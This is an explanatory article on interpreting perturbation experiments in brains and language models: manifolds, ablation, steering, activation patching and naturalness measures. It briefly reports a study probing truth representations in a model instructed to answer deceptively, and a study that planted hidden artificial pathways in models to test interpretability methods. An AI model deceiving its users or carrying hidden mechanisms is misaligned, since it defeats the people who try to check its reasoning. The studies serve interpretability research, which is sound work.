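# Interpreting null and non-selective results when internal representations are perturbed on and off the manifold

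## How perturbation experiments work, and the outcomes they can have

A perturbation experiment changes the activity inside a working system, such as a brain or an artificial neural network, and measures how the system then behaves. Neuroscientists run these experiments on animals, and researchers who study trained networks run them on language models, mostly to find out where in the system a representation lies. A representation here is a pattern of internal activity that stands for something (such as the direction in which dots are moving, or whether the subject of a sentence is plural) and that the system uses when it acts. If an experimenter changes the pattern and the behaviour changes to match, the pattern seems to be part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

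Often behaviour stays the same, or gets worse in a general way with no visible connection to what the pattern represented. When activity changes but behaviour does not, the representation sometimes lies elsewhere. Behaviour can also stay the same because the change was too small to alter a decision, or because the experimenter pushed the cells into a state they never reach on their own, in which case the result is only weak evidence about what they normally do. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, built a framework around this last possibility. They wrote it for neuroscience, but most of its terms apply to trained networks with little change.

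### Activity that carries information and activity that the system uses

Activity carries information about a variable if an observer can work out the variable from the activity. The usual tool for this is a decoder, a statistical model that predicts the variable from recorded activity. A successful decoder proves that the information is present, but not that the rest of the system uses it. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* points out that a powerful enough decoder could probably classify photographs from recordings of the retina, but this would not show that the retina's job is to classify photographs.

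The gap can be wider than that example suggests. In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) describe an imaginary animal that has to tell green from blue. Two of its neurons both fire early when the light is green and late when it is blue, so the sum of their firing times indicates the colour. The downstream circuit, however, has no information about when the light came on, so it chooses left or right by which neuron fired first, that is, by the difference between the times. Decoders can recover both the colour and the animal's choice from these neurons, but the colour information in the sum doesn't affect the choice, which depends only on the difference. Panzeri and colleagues reserve the term neural code for features that carry sensory information which the animal also uses to choose. Much of what follows depends on the readout, the computation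 that turns activity into behaviour.

Language models show a similar gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe (a simple linear decoder) for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They told the model to answer deceptively when judging factual statements true or false. They split its internal activity into thousands of features and made two rankings, one by how closely each feature aligned with the probe and one by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The top hundred features in each ranking had only 12 in common. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

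Over five repetitions with sets of about equal size, the averages were 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%, so the shared features had a bit less than twice the effect of the probe-only ones, not the fourfold effect that comparing the extremes suggests. Some of this advantage arises because the researchers selected the shared features partly for the answer's sensitivity to them. The ordering still holds, and nothing in the probe's own weights would have revealed it.

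### Why recording is not enough

Panzeri and colleagues give two explanations for why a recorded feature might predict both the stimulus and the choice on each trial, and the two fit the data equally well. The feature may send the information on to the choice, or it may only receive a copy of what another feature sends on, in which case it tracks the choice without helping to cause it. Statistics might distinguish the two explanations if the experimenter could record every relevant feature at once, but this is almost never possible in a brain. The alternative is to impose a value on the feature and see whether the choice follows.

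A perturbation experiment follows the logic of a randomised trial. The experimenter sets a variable independently of everything else that might influence the behaviour, so no hidden third factor can drive both the variable and the behaviour. Any dependence that remains between them must run from the variable to the behaviour, directly or through intermediate steps.

Jazayeri and Afraz think that what an experiment can show about causes depends on which variable the experimenter randomised. They find it misleading to sort neuroscience methods, as people often do, into recording, which gives correlations, and stimulation, which gives causes. In one of their examples, a marmoset judges where a sound comes from while electrodes record its auditory neurons, and the experimenter picks the location at random. The experiment shows that the location causes both the neural response and the behaviour,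 even though it involves no brain stimulation. The link from neural response to behaviour remains correlational.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that an area's activity influences behaviour when only the neurons projecting to it were randomised. Suppose an experimenter uses light to randomly drive the neurons in a mouse that project from area A to area B. The experimenter can then say that those neurons influence both area B and behaviour, but not whether activity in area B influences behaviour, because the neurons in area A may act through another route.

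Stimulating many cells at once brings back the confounding found in plain recordings. Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, simulated three neurons, A, B and C, with a stimulus that excites both A and B, and a connection to C from B only. The standard analysis, which counts how often C fires just after another neuron does, wrongly indicated that A also influenced C, because the stimulus made A and B fire together and so A's spikes predicted C's. Randomising when the pair is stimulated tells the experimenter something about the pair, but the separate contributions of A and B remain as confounded as in a plain recording.

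### How experimenters perturb a brain

Brain perturbations differ in how long they last, how much tissue they reach and whether they remove or add activity. A lesion destroys neurons, permanently removing them from the circuit. The drug muscimol silences neurons temporarily by imitating the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. In *Corticostriatal control of defense behavior in mice induced by auditory looming cues*, the experimenters injected 100 to 150 nanolitres of muscimol over about three minutes, tested the mice 15 to 30 minutes later, and injected saline into other mice as a control. Cooling a patch of cortex also silences it.

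All of these methods are slow compared with a decision. If an animal must see a cue, remember it for a second and then move, the tissue stays silenced throughout, and the experimenter cannot tell which of the three steps was impaired. *Distinct roles of visual, parietal, and frontal motor cortices* raises this problem about older work on short-term memory. Slow methods also give the animal time to adapt. *Fast and reversible neural inactivation in macaque cortex by optogenetic stimulation* warns that an impaired animal may try a new strategy for earning its reward, and the experimenter is then no longer testing the intended circuit.

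Optogenetics is much faster. Experimenters give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, then use light to excite or silence them. *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* reports that silencing in awake mice had a spatial resolution of only about a millimetre. Silencing spread beyond the lit area because silenced neurons stop supplying input to their neighbours. A burst of extra activity typically followed when the light went off.

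Microstimulation, the oldest way of adding activity, passes a small current through a fine electrode to excite the cells around its tip. It works best where neighbouring cells have similar properties, as they do in the columns of sensory cortex. It can show that activity in a region is enough to influence behaviour, but testing whether the behaviour needs the region requires a method that silences activity there.

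In all of these cases, the experimenter controls the neurons' firing only indirectly, by setting a drug dose, a current or a light, and the firing follows more or less closely. Jazayeri and Afraz conclude that causal statements about neural activity are a matter of degree, depending on how tightly the experimenter controls the variable of interest. In *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) reviewed experiments that silence auditory cortex and found widely varying results. The type of inactivation may be one reason, along with the species, the task and the exact location.

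### How experimenters perturb a network

An artificial neural network consists of units, each holding a number, its activation, that the network computes from the activations of other units. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer uses the output of earlier ones. A typical language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back to it. The model then uses the stream at the last position to compute a score for every possible next token. An experimenter can pause the computation at any layer, change the numbers in the stream at any position, and let the model continue from there.

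Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, argue that much of the research on how networks work internally relies on changing an internal representation and observing the output. In their set-up, which is typical, two prompts differ in a single variable, such as whether the person in "The king from Paris said that" is male or female. The experimenter replaces the stream h at a chosen layer and position in one prompt with an altered version ĥ, and counts the intervention as successful if the model then assigns a higher probability to the other prompt's pronoun than to the original one.

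The ways of making ĥ fall into a few families. Ablation removes a contribution. The crudest form sets a unit to zero, and other forms set it to its average or to the value it had on some unrelated input. Experimenters can do the same to a direction in the stream, meaning a particular weighted combination of many units. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses the formula

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

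where d is the direction, with length one, and μ is the average activity. The dot product measures how far h lies from the average along d, and subtracting that amount brings h back to the average in this one respect while everything at right angles to d stays the same.

Steering adds activity along a direction d. Its simplest form is h′ = h + αd, where α sets the strength. The same study multiplies the added part by the typical distance along d between one language and another. As a control, the experimenters add random directions of the same length. If these have the same effect, the original result did not depend on the particular direction. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that steering and decoding together make a stricter test than either alone, because a variable that can be decoded may have no effect on the output.

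Activation patching copies activity from one run of the model into another. The replacement may be the whole stream at one position, a single unit, or only the part of the stream that lies in a chosen subspace (a set of directions). Choosing the subspace is the hard part, and distributed alignment search, or DAS, does it by learning. The experimenter first writes down a simple hypothesis about the variables the network computes. A training procedure then looks for a change of coordinates, A, under which swapping certain coordinates between two runs has the effect that the hypothesis predicts. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the swap as

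ĥ = A⁻¹((I − D) A h_target + D A h_source)

where D picks out the coordinates assigned to the variable. In words, the experimenter translates both states into the new coordinates, takes the variable's coordinates from the source run and all the others from the target run, and translates the result back. The weights of the model stay fixed throughout, and only A changes during training.

This exact control over a network's internal values is far better than anything available in a brain, but the resulting state may still be abnormal. Some patching experiments, for example, multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. Grant and colleagues note that interventions on networks assume realistic internal states, and that researchers often don't test this assumption.

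### State space, manifolds and the clock

To judge whether a state is realistic, we need a way to describe every state the system could be in. We can represent each pattern of activity as a point in a space with one axis for each unit, which Jazayeri and Afraz call the state space. The state space of three neurons has three dimensions, and that of a residual stream with 2,048 numbers has 2,048.

A system visits only a small part of its state space. Neurons share inputs and drive one another, so their activities rise and fall together, and most conceivable combinations never occur. The part that the system visits during the behaviour under study is called the intrinsic manifold. It can consist of scattered pieces, because Jazayeri and Afraz explicitly don't use "manifold" in its geometric sense, which suggests a smooth surface. A perturbation is on-manifold if it moves activity to a point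 that the system also reaches on its own, and off-manifold if it moves activity anywhere else. Researchers have to estimate the manifold from a limited number of recordings, so the distinction is less clear in practice.

Jazayeri and Afraz use a clock to explain why this should matter. A Martian wants to know how a clock works and has a tool that can move each of the clock's atoms separately. Moving atoms at random would wreck the mechanism long before the Martian learned anything. The Martian would do better to turn a whole cogwheel by moving its atoms together, keeping their relative positions fixed. The wheel's angle can then vary at random without changing its shape. In this analogy, the atoms are neurons and the cogwheel is a group of neurons whose activities normally vary together.

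A perturbation that is on-manifold for one set of neurons is generally off-manifold for a larger set that includes their partners, because the partners' activity is unchanged. Similarly, turning a single cogwheel by hand puts it out of step with the rest of the clock. Jazayeri and Afraz accept this mismatch and even depend on it, since an experimenter who kept the chosen neurons in their usual relation to everything else would not have randomised anything. A claim that a perturbation is on-manifold is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the set of units.

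### Five outcomes

Behaviour needs the same treatment as neural activity, because we learn very little from knowing only that a perturbation changed behaviour. Jazayeri and Afraz recall an old riddle: if removing a transistor from a radio adds noise to the sound, is the transistor's function to reduce noise? It might be, but many kinds of damage make a radio noisy. Likewise, if silencing some type of cell makes an animal slower to respond, we can't safely infer that those cells control response time.

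They therefore ask the experimenter to choose some behavioural variables in advance, such as choice, speed or reaction time, and to measure them without any perturbation. The combinations of values that occur make up the behavioural manifold. A perturbation can leave behaviour on this manifold or push it off, and the change can be selective or non-selective. Including no change, there are five possible outcomes.

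To test for selectivity, the experimenter starts the system in several different states and drives it each time to the same target state. If the resulting behaviour is the same each time, and is the behaviour that normally accompanies the target state, then the change is selective and on the behavioural manifold. In the classic example, a monkey judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting. Microstimulation of a column of cells that prefer one direction biased the monkey's judgements towards that direction. The behaviour was ordinary and matched what the cells represent.

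If behaviour does not converge when the activity does, the change is non-selective. A monkey might respond more slowly whichever column the current excites, or favour the left target regardless of the dots. Slow responses and leftward choices both occur without stimulation, so behaviour is still on its manifold, but the effect is unrelated to what the cells represent.

Changes off the behavioural manifold can also be selective or non-selective. A selective change would be a new behaviour that reliably accompanies a particular target state. For example, the monkey might look at one empty part of the screen whenever one column is active, and at a different empty part whenever another is. If the change were non-selective, the monkey would look at various odd places regardless of which column was active. Whether a behaviour counts as on the manifold depends on what the experimenter measures.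 An experimenter who records only which of two levers an animal presses will never see an off-manifold behaviour, because the animal also presses both levers without perturbation.

The fifth outcome is a null result, meaning no detected change in the measured behaviour. On-manifold and off-manifold perturbations can each produce any of the five outcomes, and Jazayeri and Afraz argue that each combination of perturbation type and outcome needs its own interpretation.

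### A four-unit example

A small system whose workings are fully known shows how misleading an outcome can be. The stimulus x is either +1 or −1, equally often. Three units copy it, so that h1 = h2 = h3 = x, and a fourth, h4, holds random noise. The readout adds h1 and h2, then chooses "right" if the sum is positive, "left" if it is negative, and either one at random if it is zero. The correct choice is right for x = +1 and left for x = −1, so the undisturbed system is always correct.

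In recordings, h1, h2 and h3 each predict both the stimulus and the choice perfectly, so recording alone cannot reveal that h3 is idle. The intrinsic manifold has two separate pieces. The first three units are all +1 in one piece and all −1 in the other, and h4 can take any of its usual values in both. Flipping a unit reverses its sign, which is equivalent to patching in its value from a run with the other stimulus. The table gives the results for x = +1, and those for x = −1 are the mirror image. It omits h4 because h4 is independent of the other units and adding it to any set of flipped units changes nothing.

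| Perturbation | h1, h2, h3 afterwards | h1 + h2 | Choice | On-manifold for | Off-manifold for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1, +1, +1 | +2 | Right | Every set | No set |
| Flip h3 | +1, +1, −1 | +2 | Right, no change | h3 alone | h3 with h1 or h2 |
| Set h1 to 0 | 0, +1, +1 | +1 | Right, no change | No set that includes h1 | h1, even alone |
| Flip h1 | −1, +1, +1 | 0 | Random | h1 alone | h1 with h2 or h3 |
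| Flip h1 and h2 | −1, −1, +1 | −2 | Left | h1 and h2 together | h3 with h1 or h2 |
| Flip h1, h2 and h3 | −1, −1, −1 | −2 | Left | Every set | No set |

Flipping h3 changes nothing, which in this case correctly indicates that the readout does not use h3, even though the unit carries perfect information about the stimulus. Because h3 is −1 on half of all trials, the perturbation is on-manifold for h3 alone, but it makes h3 disagree with its two neighbours, which never happens in normal running.

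Setting h1 to 0 does not change the choice either, but the same conclusion would be wrong here, because the readout depends on h1 as much as on any other unit. The perturbation halves the sum, from 2 to 1, but the choice depends only on the sign, and h2 is enough to keep it positive. h1 also never takes the value 0, so this perturbation is off-manifold even for the single unit. Replacing h1 with its average over both stimuli gives the same null result, because that average is also 0. Replacing h1 with its value from a randomly chosen other trial does reveal the dependence. Half the time the value is the same as before and the choice does not change. The other half it is reversed, so the sum is 0 and the choice is random. Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 75%. All three procedures are called ablation, but only the third affects accuracy here.

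Flipping h1 completely makes the sum 0 for either stimulus, so accuracy drops to 50% for both, a non-selective loss. An experimenter who expected h1 to control the choice would have predicted a reversal but would see guessing, as if the perturbation had caused general damage. Yet h1 is half of the mechanism, and −1 is an ordinary value for it. Accuracy drops because h1 and h2 now contradict each other, which they never do without the perturbation. If the experimenter records only the choices, behaviour is still on its manifold, since left and right both occur normally. If they also record accuracy, behaviour is off its manifold, because the unperturbed system never guesses.

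Flipping h1 and h2 together reverses the choice for both stimuli. This is a selective outcome on the behavioural manifold, and it correctly shows that the two units are sufficient to control the choice. The flip is on-manifold for the pair but off-manifold for any set of units that includes h3 and at least one of them.

Flipping all three units gives exactly the same reversal. This perturbation is as natural as possible, because it puts all four units in the on-manifold state that the opposite stimulus would have produced. But it is less useful for finding the mechanism, because the result would be the same if h3 mattered as much as the others or if h3 were the only unit that mattered. Like neuron A in the simulation by Lepperød and colleagues, h3 is active alongside the real cause and cannot be distinguished from it.

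After a selective outcome, Jazayeri and Afraz advise looking for a smaller set of units that still controls the behaviour, and in this system that works. Flipping h1 and h2 together reverses the choice, but flipping either one alone does not. Flipping h3 with either h1 or h2 gives chance performance. Every step of this search after the first puts the three copying units into a combination that they never produce without perturbation.

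The same holds for a fully randomised design. The experimenter sets h1, h2 and h3 independently to +1 or −1, whatever the stimulus. The system chooses right on 75% of trials when h1 is +1 and on 25% when it is −1. The percentages are the same for h2, but both are 50% for h3, so h3 is easy to identify as the idle unit. But six of the design's eight combinations of values never occur without intervention.

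Other changes do not affect the readout, however large they are. For example, raising h1 and lowering h2 by the same amount leaves their sum unchanged. This direction, the h3 axis, the h4 axis and all their combinations form the behavioural null space, the directions in which activity can change without changing the output. A null result alone does not show that a perturbation lies in this space. Setting h1 to 0 gave a null result even though the readout is fully sensitive to changes in that direction, and a change twice as large in the same direction reduced the choice to guessing.

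In this example, the readout follows a single rule, the sign of h1 + h2, in every state, natural or not, so the six unnatural combinations are as good a guide to the mechanism as the two natural ones. An experimenter studying a cortex or a language model does not know the rule beforehand and cannot assume that the rule that holds on the manifold also holds off it.

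## What it means for a perturbation to be on or off the manifold

Whether a perturbation is on or off the manifold depends on the chosen units, as with the clock, on which behaviour the experimenter recorded to learn what is natural, and on when the perturbation happens. It is also a matter of degree, and common measures of how natural a state is can rank the same two states in opposite orders.

### Which units, and during which task

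Jazayeri and Afraz use an example with three neurons to show that whether a perturbation is on the manifold depends on which units are considered. The natural states of the three neurons form a curved surface in three dimensions. For neurons 2 and 3 alone, the manifold is the projection of this surface onto the plane of those two neurons. An experimenter can move neurons 2 and 3 from one point in the projection to another and still push the three-neuron state off the surface, because neuron 1 keeps its old value.

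A perturbation that is on-manifold for some set of units is also on-manifold for every smaller set within it, because a point on the manifold always projects to a point within the manifold's projection. The converse is false, since a state can look ordinary on every smaller set of units and still be one that the system never produces. Checking units one at a time is therefore a very weak test. Liu and Chen used this weakness when they planted artificial pathways in language models. One kind of pathway acts through 128 units and keeps each of them within the range it covers on natural prompts, so only the combination of values is abnormal.

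Whether a pattern is on the manifold also depends on the task, since a pattern that never occurs while a monkey judges moving dots could be common when the animal looks for food. Jazayeri and Afraz suggest using more tasks and measuring more behavioural variables, which enlarges both the neural and the behavioural manifold. They follow the example of Penfield and Jasper, who stimulated the cortex of human patients and asked them what they perceived, because a patient can report far more than a monkey choosing between two targets.

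Grant and colleagues use a narrower standard for networks. If an intervention is supposed to make a network treat an input as class A, they compare the altered state only with the states that natural class-A inputs produce. A state outside that set counts as divergent even if class-B inputs routinely produce it. This standard is sensible for a claim about how the network normally arrives at A, but it means two researchers can reasonably classify the same altered state differently.

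### A natural state at the wrong moment

Suppose activity passes through states A1 to A10 in order during a trial, and an experimenter pushes it straight from A3 to A10. Each state is natural, but the brain never makes this jump on its own. Jazayeri and Afraz handle this by adding time as another axis, so that every moment has its own manifold. A perturbation is then fully on-manifold only if it produces, and continues to produce, patterns that lie on the manifold for the moment at which they occur.

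Their example is a birdsong experiment by Long and Fee (2008), *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, which cooled HVC, a region of the songbird forebrain that helps to produce song. A zebra finch repeats a motif lasting half a second to a second, and its timing varies by only about 1% between renditions. The HVC neurons that drive the next region each fire one burst of about six milliseconds per motif, always at the same point, and Long and Fee think of the sequence as a chain of falling dominoes. Mild cooling slows neurons without silencing them.

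All ten birds sang more slowly when HVC was cold, with motifs 16.9% to 44.9% longer than normal, but the sound of the syllables hardly changed. The song slowed by close to 3% per degree of cooling at every timescale, from the fine structure inside a syllable (2.88%) to the interval between the starts of successive motifs (3.19%).

Jazayeri and Afraz read this as a perturbation that is off-manifold in time but on-manifold at each instant, because HVC still goes through its usual patterns, but too slowly. The nearly normal sounds support that reading, though they are only indirect evidence of what the neurons were doing. The behaviour was also unnatural, since a motif 30% too long is far outside the usual variation, yet the experiment was very informative about what controls the song's tempo.

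Jazayeri and Afraz conclude from such cases that if a perturbation ignores fine timing but still controls the behaviour selectively, the experimenter may not need to study fine timing to explain that behaviour. If the perturbation doesn't control the behaviour selectively, one possible reason is that it ignored fine timing.

In a language model, a similar problem arises across positions in the text. Suppose an experimenter runs the prompt "The king from Paris said that" and, after the fourth layer, replaces the stream at "king" with the stream at that position from the same prompt about a queen. The new vector is natural for its position because it occurred there in the queen prompt. But the first four layers have also passed information from earlier words to later ones, so the stream at "said" may already carry traces of a male subject. The layers from the fifth on would then receive a female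 subject at one position and traces of a male subject at another, a combination that neither prompt produces.

The mismatch depends on the layer. Before the first layer, no information has moved between positions, so replacing the vector for "king" has the same effect as typing a different word, and the resulting run is natural. Replacing the stream at every position also avoids the mismatch, at any layer, but the rest of the run then repeats the run about the queen. As in the four-unit example, the most natural perturbation does the least to narrow down where the information is.

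### Why perturbations usually leave the manifold

Suppose the manifold is flat and has k dimensions, inside a state space with N. The experimenter pushes activity by one unit of length in a random direction. The squares of the push's N coordinates add up to 1, and since no direction is special, each square is 1/N on average. Choose the coordinate axes so that k of them lie along the manifold. The squares of those k coordinates then add up to about k/N, so the part of the push that lies along the manifold has a length of about

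√(k/N)

For k = 10 and N = 1,000, the part of the push along the manifold has a length of 0.1, and the part pointing away from it has a length of about 0.995. The push therefore moves activity roughly ten times as far off the manifold as along it, and this ratio increases as N grows. Jazayeri and Afraz conclude that a search by random perturbation can be ineffective even when the chosen neurons contain the neural code.

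The same arithmetic applies to the random directions that researchers use as controls. *Steering the Language Axis* uses a state space with 2,048 dimensions and notes that a random vector is nearly at right angles to the direction being tested. The typical overlap is 1/√2048, or about 0.02. By the same reasoning, a random vector has little overlap with the other directions in which natural activity varies, unless there are very many of them. It is therefore a good control for the size of a perturbation but a poorer one for how close the perturbation stays to the manifold, because a tested direction derived from natural activity probably stays much closer.

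Few experimenters perturb activity at random. When microstimulation excites a column of cells that prefer the same direction of motion, it drives cells whose activity normally rises and falls together. Their manifold is close to a line, and Jazayeri and Afraz argue that this is why such a crude tool can leave activity near a natural state.

A direction taken from natural activity can lead off the manifold if the manifold is curved. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares two ways of steering a language model's predictions from one target distribution to another. Steering along a straight line between the average states for the two targets produced predictions that matched neither target well. Steering along a curve fitted to the natural states in between kept the predictions much closer to the intended ones.

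Patching can go wrong in another way, because it combines parts of two natural states and the combination need not be natural. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Take two of them, u = (u1, u2) and v = (v1, v2), and build a new state from the first coordinate of u and the second coordinate of v. The result, (u1, v2), is outside the disc whenever

u1² + v2² > r²

With r = 1, u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the new state is (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin.

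Grant and colleagues prove that patching stays on the manifold for every pair of states and every choice of coordinates if, and only if, the manifold contains every combination of the values its coordinates take individually. If the manifold contains every combination, it contains the patched ones. For the converse, suppose patching never leaves the manifold, and pick any permitted value for each coordinate. Some natural state has the chosen value of the first coordinate, another has the chosen value of the second, and so on. Patching these values into the first state one at a time builds the full combination, which must therefore be natural.

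The only convex shapes (those without dents or holes) that pass this test are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, so discs, ellipsoids and tilted boxes fail. An experimenter who always swaps the same group of coordinates needs only that any values of that group can occur with any values of the rest. In the four-unit example, the noise unit h4 meets this weaker condition, but h1 does not because it always agrees with h2 and h3. DAS could in principle find a group that varies freely, but its standard training rewards only the predicted change in output.

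A combination of values that never occurs naturally can be harmless. Grant and colleagues describe a case in which later layers use only the sign of a patched coordinate, so a value that is too small for its context has the same effect as the usual one.

### Measurements in language models

Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in three kinds of intervention that other researchers had published. One was mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between the average activity in two conditions. They replicated an experiment of this type on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 100 contexts and four token positions at every layer.

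Another was reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary and rebuilds the state from them. The rebuilt state always differs slightly from the original. They compared 2,000 rebuilt states from layer 25 of the same model with 2,000 natural ones. For DAS, they compared 1,000 altered states with 1,000 natural ones in a replication of an earlier study.

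Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, which treats two sets of states as piles of earth and finds the smallest average distance the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other. Two samples of natural states also differ a little by chance, so the researchers subtracted a baseline computed from natural states alone. They found divergence with all three methods, even where the interventions had produced the expected behaviour with high accuracy.

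These results show that standard procedures can move activity off its natural distribution, but not how often this happens in general, because the experiments covered three methods and, for two of them, a single layer. Grant and colleagues add that divergence doesn't by itself make the original conclusions wrong. They chose layer 10 for the mean-difference plot because the excess distance was smallest there, but they note that this distance did not always match how far apart the two sets looked.

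### What counts as natural

Part of the difficulty is that "natural" has several definitions, which can disagree, as a small example shows. Suppose the natural states form a ring of radius 1, the edge of the earlier disc, and the experimenter has recorded a very large number of them, evenly spread. Consider two states off the ring. One is its centre, where replacing activity with its average would put the system. The other is (1, 1), which patching produced above.

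| Definition or measure | Any state on the ring | The centre | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support of the data | Natural | Not natural | Not natural |
| Convex hull | Natural | Natural | Not natural |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.41 | 0 | 2 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | About 0 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Local principal components | About 0 | 1 | 0.41 |

Grant and colleagues formally define divergence using the support of the data, which is the set of all states that natural inputs can produce. This definition classifies both states correctly, but it doesn't measure degrees of divergence, and it treats a state that occurs once in a million inputs the same as the most common one. Experimenters also can't observe the support directly. They have only a finite sample, and almost every new natural state will differ from all those in the sample, so in practice they have to use one of the other measures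 instead.

The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of natural states. It includes everything inside the ring, even the centre, where the system never is. In the four-unit example, the hull of h1's two values includes 0, which h1 never takes. An intervention can therefore stay inside the hull and still produce an unnatural state.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state a is from the average μ, in units of how much natural activity varies in each direction:

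D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the units vary and how much they vary together. A step in a direction that hardly varies counts for a lot, and the same step in a highly variable direction counts for little. This works well if the natural states form a single oval cloud. On the ring it gives absurd results, because it makes the centre more natural than any of the natural states.

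The number of dimensions also makes a fixed threshold hard to choose. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, fits one cloud to each component of the network and flags a patched state if D is greater than 2. But for natural states in d dimensions, D² averages d, so a typical D is about √d. For a component with 2,048 dimensions that is about 45, so the threshold, taken literally, would flag practically every natural state. On the two-dimensional ring, it would narrowly miss (1, 1). Liu and Chen first reduced activity to 200 dimensions, which makes the covariance easier to estimate, but D for natural states should still be around 14.

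The distance to the nearest natural state works well for the ring, but it depends on how densely the experimenter has sampled. A natural state in a thinly sampled region can be further from its nearest neighbour than an unnatural state just outside a densely sampled one. This distance also ignores direction, so a short step off the manifold counts the same as an equally short step into a gap between samples.

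Local principal components take direction into account. The experimenter finds the natural states nearest to the altered one and computes the few directions in which they vary most. These directions define a flat approximation to that part of the manifold, and the measure is the altered state's distance from it. Because the approximation extends without limit, the measure can miss states far outside the natural range. If natural states lie on a line between −1 and 1, a state at 15 on the same line has a distance of zero, even though nothing like it occurs naturally. Interventions that amplify a natural direction are liable to produce such states.

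Earth mover's distance isn't in the table because it compares whole sets of states and can't measure whether a single state is abnormal. Suppose an experimenter shuffles the states of a thousand prompts so that each prompt gets another prompt's state. The set of states is unchanged, so the distance is zero, yet nearly every state is now in the wrong context. Comparing only states from the same class, as Grant and colleagues do, removes some of this problem. The distance is also an average, so it can be small even when a few states in a large sample are very abnormal.

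Simpler checks have similar weaknesses. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering, patching and added noise all kept activity in Google's Gemma 3 within its natural distribution, because the altered and original states had cosines above 0.99 and differed in length by at most 10%. However, natural states at the same positions mostly had cosines between 0.997 and 1 with each other. A cosine of 0.997 is an angle of about 4 degrees and a cosine of 0.99 is about 8, so an intervention could meet the reported bound and still turn the state further than natural variation usually does. The actual cosines may have been well above 0.99, but the bound alone doesn't establish that the activity stayed within its natural distribution.

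None of these measures captures how the rest of the network responds to the altered state, and two states at the same distance from the original can have very different effects. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* compares states rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder with random states at the same distance from the original. At every layer, the rebuilt states disturbed the model's next-token predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random states did.

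The projection argument suggests a partial explanation. A random step overlaps little with the directions in which natural activity varies, and later layers may be less sensitive to the remaining directions. If so, the size of the gap must depend on how the experimenter draws the random states, and *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT-2* revisits the comparison with a different random baseline. With either baseline, distance alone is a poor predictor of a perturbation's effect, and Liu and Chen found that it also poorly predicts whether an intervention worked through the model's normal mechanism.

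### The intended and the achieved perturbation

So far the experimenter has known exactly what the altered state was, but this is rarely true in a brain. Jazayeri and Afraz describe two ways the achieved perturbation can differ from the intended one. An off-target effect is a change that the tool directly causes in something other than its target, as when a current meant for one cluster of cells also excites nerve fibres passing through it. A secondary effect is a change that the target passes on to other cells.

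Secondary effects can push an otherwise on-manifold perturbation off the manifold. Jazayeri and Afraz compare two circuits in which an experimenter drives neuron 2 to a high but ordinary level. If the neurons are not connected, only neuron 2 changes and activity stays on the manifold. In the other circuit, neuron 2 excites neuron 1. Normally another input cancels this excitation over part of the range, so neuron 1 stays constant while neuron 2 varies. Driving neuron 2 from outside upsets this balance, so neuron 1 also changes and the pair reaches a combination of activity levels that does not occur naturally. Randomising a neuron removes the influence of its inputs, but the neuron still affects everything it projects to.

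Long and Fee also used metal probes to cool RA, the region that receives HVC's output, and at the highest currents the birds sang slightly more slowly. This was an off-target effect, because the device also cooled HVC about 30% as much as it cooled RA. Cooling RA by 10 degrees would cool HVC by about 3, which on the earlier measurements is enough to slow the song by 8% or 9%. The cooling of HVC accounted for the whole slowdown, and after correcting for it, they found no evidence that RA's temperature affects the timing of the song.

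They also checked that the probe had affected RA at all. In anaesthetised birds, 10 degrees of cooling reduced the regular spontaneous firing of RA neurons about 2.5-fold, but had much less effect on the bursts that input from HVC triggers. These bursts are probably closer to what RA does during song.

Suppressing neural activity can have mixed secondary effects. Andrei, Debes and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, used light to suppress excitatory cells in the upper layers of the primary visual cortex (V1) of two monkeys. The monkeys had to detect striped patterns of varying contrast, and the light was on during half of the trials. Firing next to the light fell by only 24.9% on average, so suppression was partial even at the target.

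The researchers then recorded cells about 300 micrometres away. Of those whose firing the light changed, 42.5% fired less at every contrast, 28.5% fired more at low contrast and less at high contrast, 20.1% did the opposite, and 8.9% fired more at every contrast. These percentages leave out cells that the light didn't affect, so they don't measure how common side effects are.

Stray light is unlikely to explain the changes in distant cells. Those that fired less took 92.9 milliseconds to do so, compared with 31.2 for cells next to the light, and the distant cells' firing did not change when the screen was blank. The researchers call these effects off-target, but in Jazayeri and Afraz's terms they are secondary, because they reached the distant cells through the network.

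The monkeys' performance got consistently worse only when overall activity fell at both the illuminated site and the distant one. When the distant cells' responses were mixed, the effects on performance were mixed too. An experimenter who had not recorded at the distant site would have described every session as the same suppression of V1 and would have had no explanation for the inconsistent results.

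In an artificial network, secondary effects are usually what the experimenter wants to measure. Even with exact control, a perturbation can still have something like an off-target effect if one direction carries more than one variable. Suppose the direction for a text's language has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction for its formality. A step of 10 along the language direction then also moves activity by 3 along the formality direction, and the output may respond to either change.

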